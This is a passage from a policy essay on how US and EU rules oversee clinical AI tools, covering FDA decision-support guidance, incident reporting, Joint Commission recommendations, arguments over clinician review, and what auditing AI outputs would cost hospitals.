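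On 6 January 2026 the FDA published new guidance on how it interprets these conditions. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one recommendation instead of several options was generally a device. The agency now intends not to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Critics had argued that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, but according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has kept its overall approach.

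National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the change to the administration's support for deregulation and generative AI. The guidance has no separate test for generative AI. The FDA judges generative AI, like other software, by the role its output plays in a decision. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that such guidance describes the agency's thinking and is not legally enforceable. The Cures Act is binding, but where the FDA has only promised not to enforce a rule, the rule remains in place and a later administration could start enforcing it.

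The fourth condition makes the possibility of review a legal substitute for testing. Congress did not require anyone to measure whether doctors review the software's reasons or catch mistakes in them. A busy doctor may read "pain began after exercise" and agree with the software that the man has a strain, without noticing that the reasons omit his long flight.

The FDA is also still struggling to fit language models into its rules for devices, according to Price. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes and then make them without a new application. In Price's example, a plan for software that assesses skin lesions could allow new smartphone cameras but not a version for patients, because that would change the intended use. A language model's behaviour can change whenever someone rewrites the prompt or supplies different documents, and such changes are hard to list in advance.

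Once a device is in use, the FDA relies heavily on incident reports. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but individual clinicians do not have to. Manufacturers submit almost 97% of reports. Price cites a study of reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023, in which five devices accounted for 98% of the reports. Across all devices, almost a third of reports arrive late. As at VA, even complete reporting would not give an error rate.

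On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on better ways to measure how AI devices perform in practice. It asked which metrics to use, how to detect changes in inputs and outputs, how to combine human and automated monitoring, and how to use clinical outcomes and user feedback. These are the right questions, but a request for comment imposes no duties. In 2026, Price described the work as continuing. ECRI's FDA contract to help develop an evaluation method, announced in November, suggests that the agency still had no settled method a year after asking. It is unclear whether the responses will lead to guidance, and any guidance would apply directly only to devices, not to the general chat tool.

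### Accreditation and voluntary guidance

The Joint Commission, a private non-profit, accredits most US hospitals. Accreditation is formally voluntary, but Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, accepts it as evidence that a hospital meets its conditions for payment. A new accreditation standard can therefore affect hospitals almost as strongly as a law.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission published guidance on the responsible use of AI together with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group of health systems and technology companies. It recommends that hospitals have:

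- policies and a governance structure for AI
- protections for patients' privacy, and openness with them about its use
- data security
- continuing quality monitoring
- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety incidents
- assessment of risk and bias
- training for staff

The guidance applies to AI tools whether or not the FDA regulates them, including general chat tools that device law does not cover. It is not an accreditation standard, so a hospital can ignore it without losing accreditation. Hospitals also choose their own metrics and sample sizes.

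The two organisations planned to follow the guidance with practical playbooks and a voluntary certification. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, treats the Joint Commission's certification rules as something hospitals must now consider. Certification could give patients some assurance that a hospital has a monitoring process, but it will not show how often the AI is wrong unless assessors also grade a sample of outputs.

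### Price's case against relying on clinicians

In the United States, regulators such as the FDA review some AI products, and hospitals are supposed to test AI locally. Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that both leave much of the remaining oversight to the clinician using the AI, who is poorly prepared for it.

In an interview with Michigan Law, Price describes two main problems with relying on clinicians to check AI tools. Clinicians are often ineffective as checkers because of time pressure, automation bias, and, for many, having trained before anyone taught doctors about AI. They are also often unavailable. A tool that does an ophthalmologist's work could help a clinic that has no ophthalmologist, but not if an ophthalmologist must check every answer.

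Where clinicians do stay in the loop, he wants regulators and hospitals to specify their job. Explaining a result kindly to a patient is different from checking whether it is accurate, and a doctor may be good at one but lack time for the other. He also wants training for clinicians and monitoring of how the human and the AI perform together over time.

In the longer term, The Regulatory Review reports, he wants developers to test AI with minimal oversight in settings where no specialist is available. Once the product is in use, experts would spot-check it or audit random samples. Safety would depend on measured performance rather than on the assumption that a doctor will catch the software's errors.

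US law currently gives developers little reason to prove that a diagnostic aid is safe without a doctor. A company that did so and sold the aid on that basis would lose the Cures Act exemption, while a competitor that relied on doctors to review the reasons for its aid's recommendations could keep it.

The proposal is also more practical for a tool with one task than for a tool with many. A developer needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error to show that such errors affect no more than 0.1% of outputs. That is feasible for a tool that screens photographs of the eye, but testing all 849 types of task in ChatEHR this way would take more than 2.5 million cases.

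### The case for keeping a responsible clinician

A patient who suffers harm needs someone to hold accountable. If a named doctor approved the treatment, the patient can ask for an explanation, complain to the licensing board or sue. An AI has no licence that a board could revoke, and its supplier may have disclaimed liability in its terms of service.

In a forthcoming article summarised by Bar-Ilan University, Pelled and Tavory argue that much AI regulation treats patients as independent people exercising their rights. But patients are often frightened, confused or too ill to judge advice, and they depend on a professional to look after their interests. Telling them that an AI was involved does little to help them.

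The strongest practical argument is that the clinician may know things the AI doesn't. The doctor can see that a man with a swollen calf is short of breath, or remember that his brother died of a clot. Auditing the AI's text against the record would not reveal such gaps.

Being responsible for a decision can distort a doctor's judgement, though. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who sees what looks like a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but an AI has flagged it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's result could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while rejecting it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking liability for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. Doctors in this position may order the biopsy mainly to protect themselves.

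These are good reasons to have a clinician make the decision or take responsibility for it, and even Price expects people to remain in the loop in many settings for a long time. But they don't show that the clinician will catch the AI's errors. The disagreement is over whether a regulator should count a clinician's review as a safety measure without testing it. Regulators should not do so, given the experimental evidence. If a company's safety case depends on doctors catching 80% of the errors, the company should have to show that they do.

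### What can be measured, and who pays

Most of the rules produce something an inspector can check, but usually it is a document or a software feature.

| Rule | Legal force | What an inspector can check | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for medical devices from August 2028 | Whether staff can override and stop the system | Provider for the design, hospital for reviewers' time |
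| AI Act, Article 26 | Binding for medical devices from August 2028 | Named overseers, incident reports, six months of logs | Hospital |
| AI Act, Article 72 | No practical effect on medical devices before August 2028 | Whether the provider has a monitoring plan and follows it | Provider |
| Cures Act exemption | Binding, with non-binding FDA guidance | Whether the software shows the basis for its advice | Hospital, through clinicians' time |
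| FDA incident reports | Binding for devices | Whether reports are complete and on time | Manufacturers and hospitals |
| Joint Commission guidance | Voluntary | Whether policies, training and monitoring exist | Hospital |

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate or a minimum number of outputs to review, although Utah's agreement with Doctronic specifies how many cases physicians must check. The White House memorandum requires federal agencies to monitor AI they class as high-impact. Because a single error limit for all of medicine would make little sense, a regulator could require each hospital to state its own limit, how many outputs it reviewed and what it found, which an inspector could check as easily as an organisation chart.

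Estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act are rough. *Balancing Innovation and Control* (Bignami, Russo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study for the European Commission that put it at up to €29,277 a year for one AI system, with certification adding €16,800 to €23,000. The study was done before legislators had settled the Act's final text. The annual sum, about $34,000, would pay for 285 hours of review at the $120 an hour Stanford uses, or some 3,400 outputs at five minutes each. That would be a reasonable audit of one fixed task, but the money also has to cover documentation, data management and cybersecurity.

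The cost of reviewing AI outputs hardly depends on a hospital's size. Suppose a hospital has four generative AI tools, about the US average among hospitals that use them, and reviews 100 outputs from each every month. At the same speed and hourly rate, this takes 400 hours and costs $48,000 a year. That is 8 cents per output if the hospital's tools produce 50,000 outputs a month, and $2 if they produce 2,000. A small hospital can't review many fewer outputs without making the audit less precise, because precision depends far more on the sample size than on the total number of outputs.

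Price argues that US insurers rarely pay for this work, so poorer hospitals can't afford it and richer ones have little incentive to do it. Shared testing laboratories, which the Coalition for Health AI has proposed, could spread some of the cost, but not the cost of finding local faults. Suppliers could also pay. They would probably raise their prices to cover it, so the price of a tool would at least reflect the cost of checking it.

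Price suggests that Medicare could require hospitals to share performance data and accounts of what worked as a condition of payment for using AI. Medicare already links some hospital payments to how many patients are readmitted within 30 days. Price's condition would suit a diagnostic test that hospitals can bill for, but it would be harder to apply when a doctor asks a chatbot for a chart summary, because no one bills Medicare for that.
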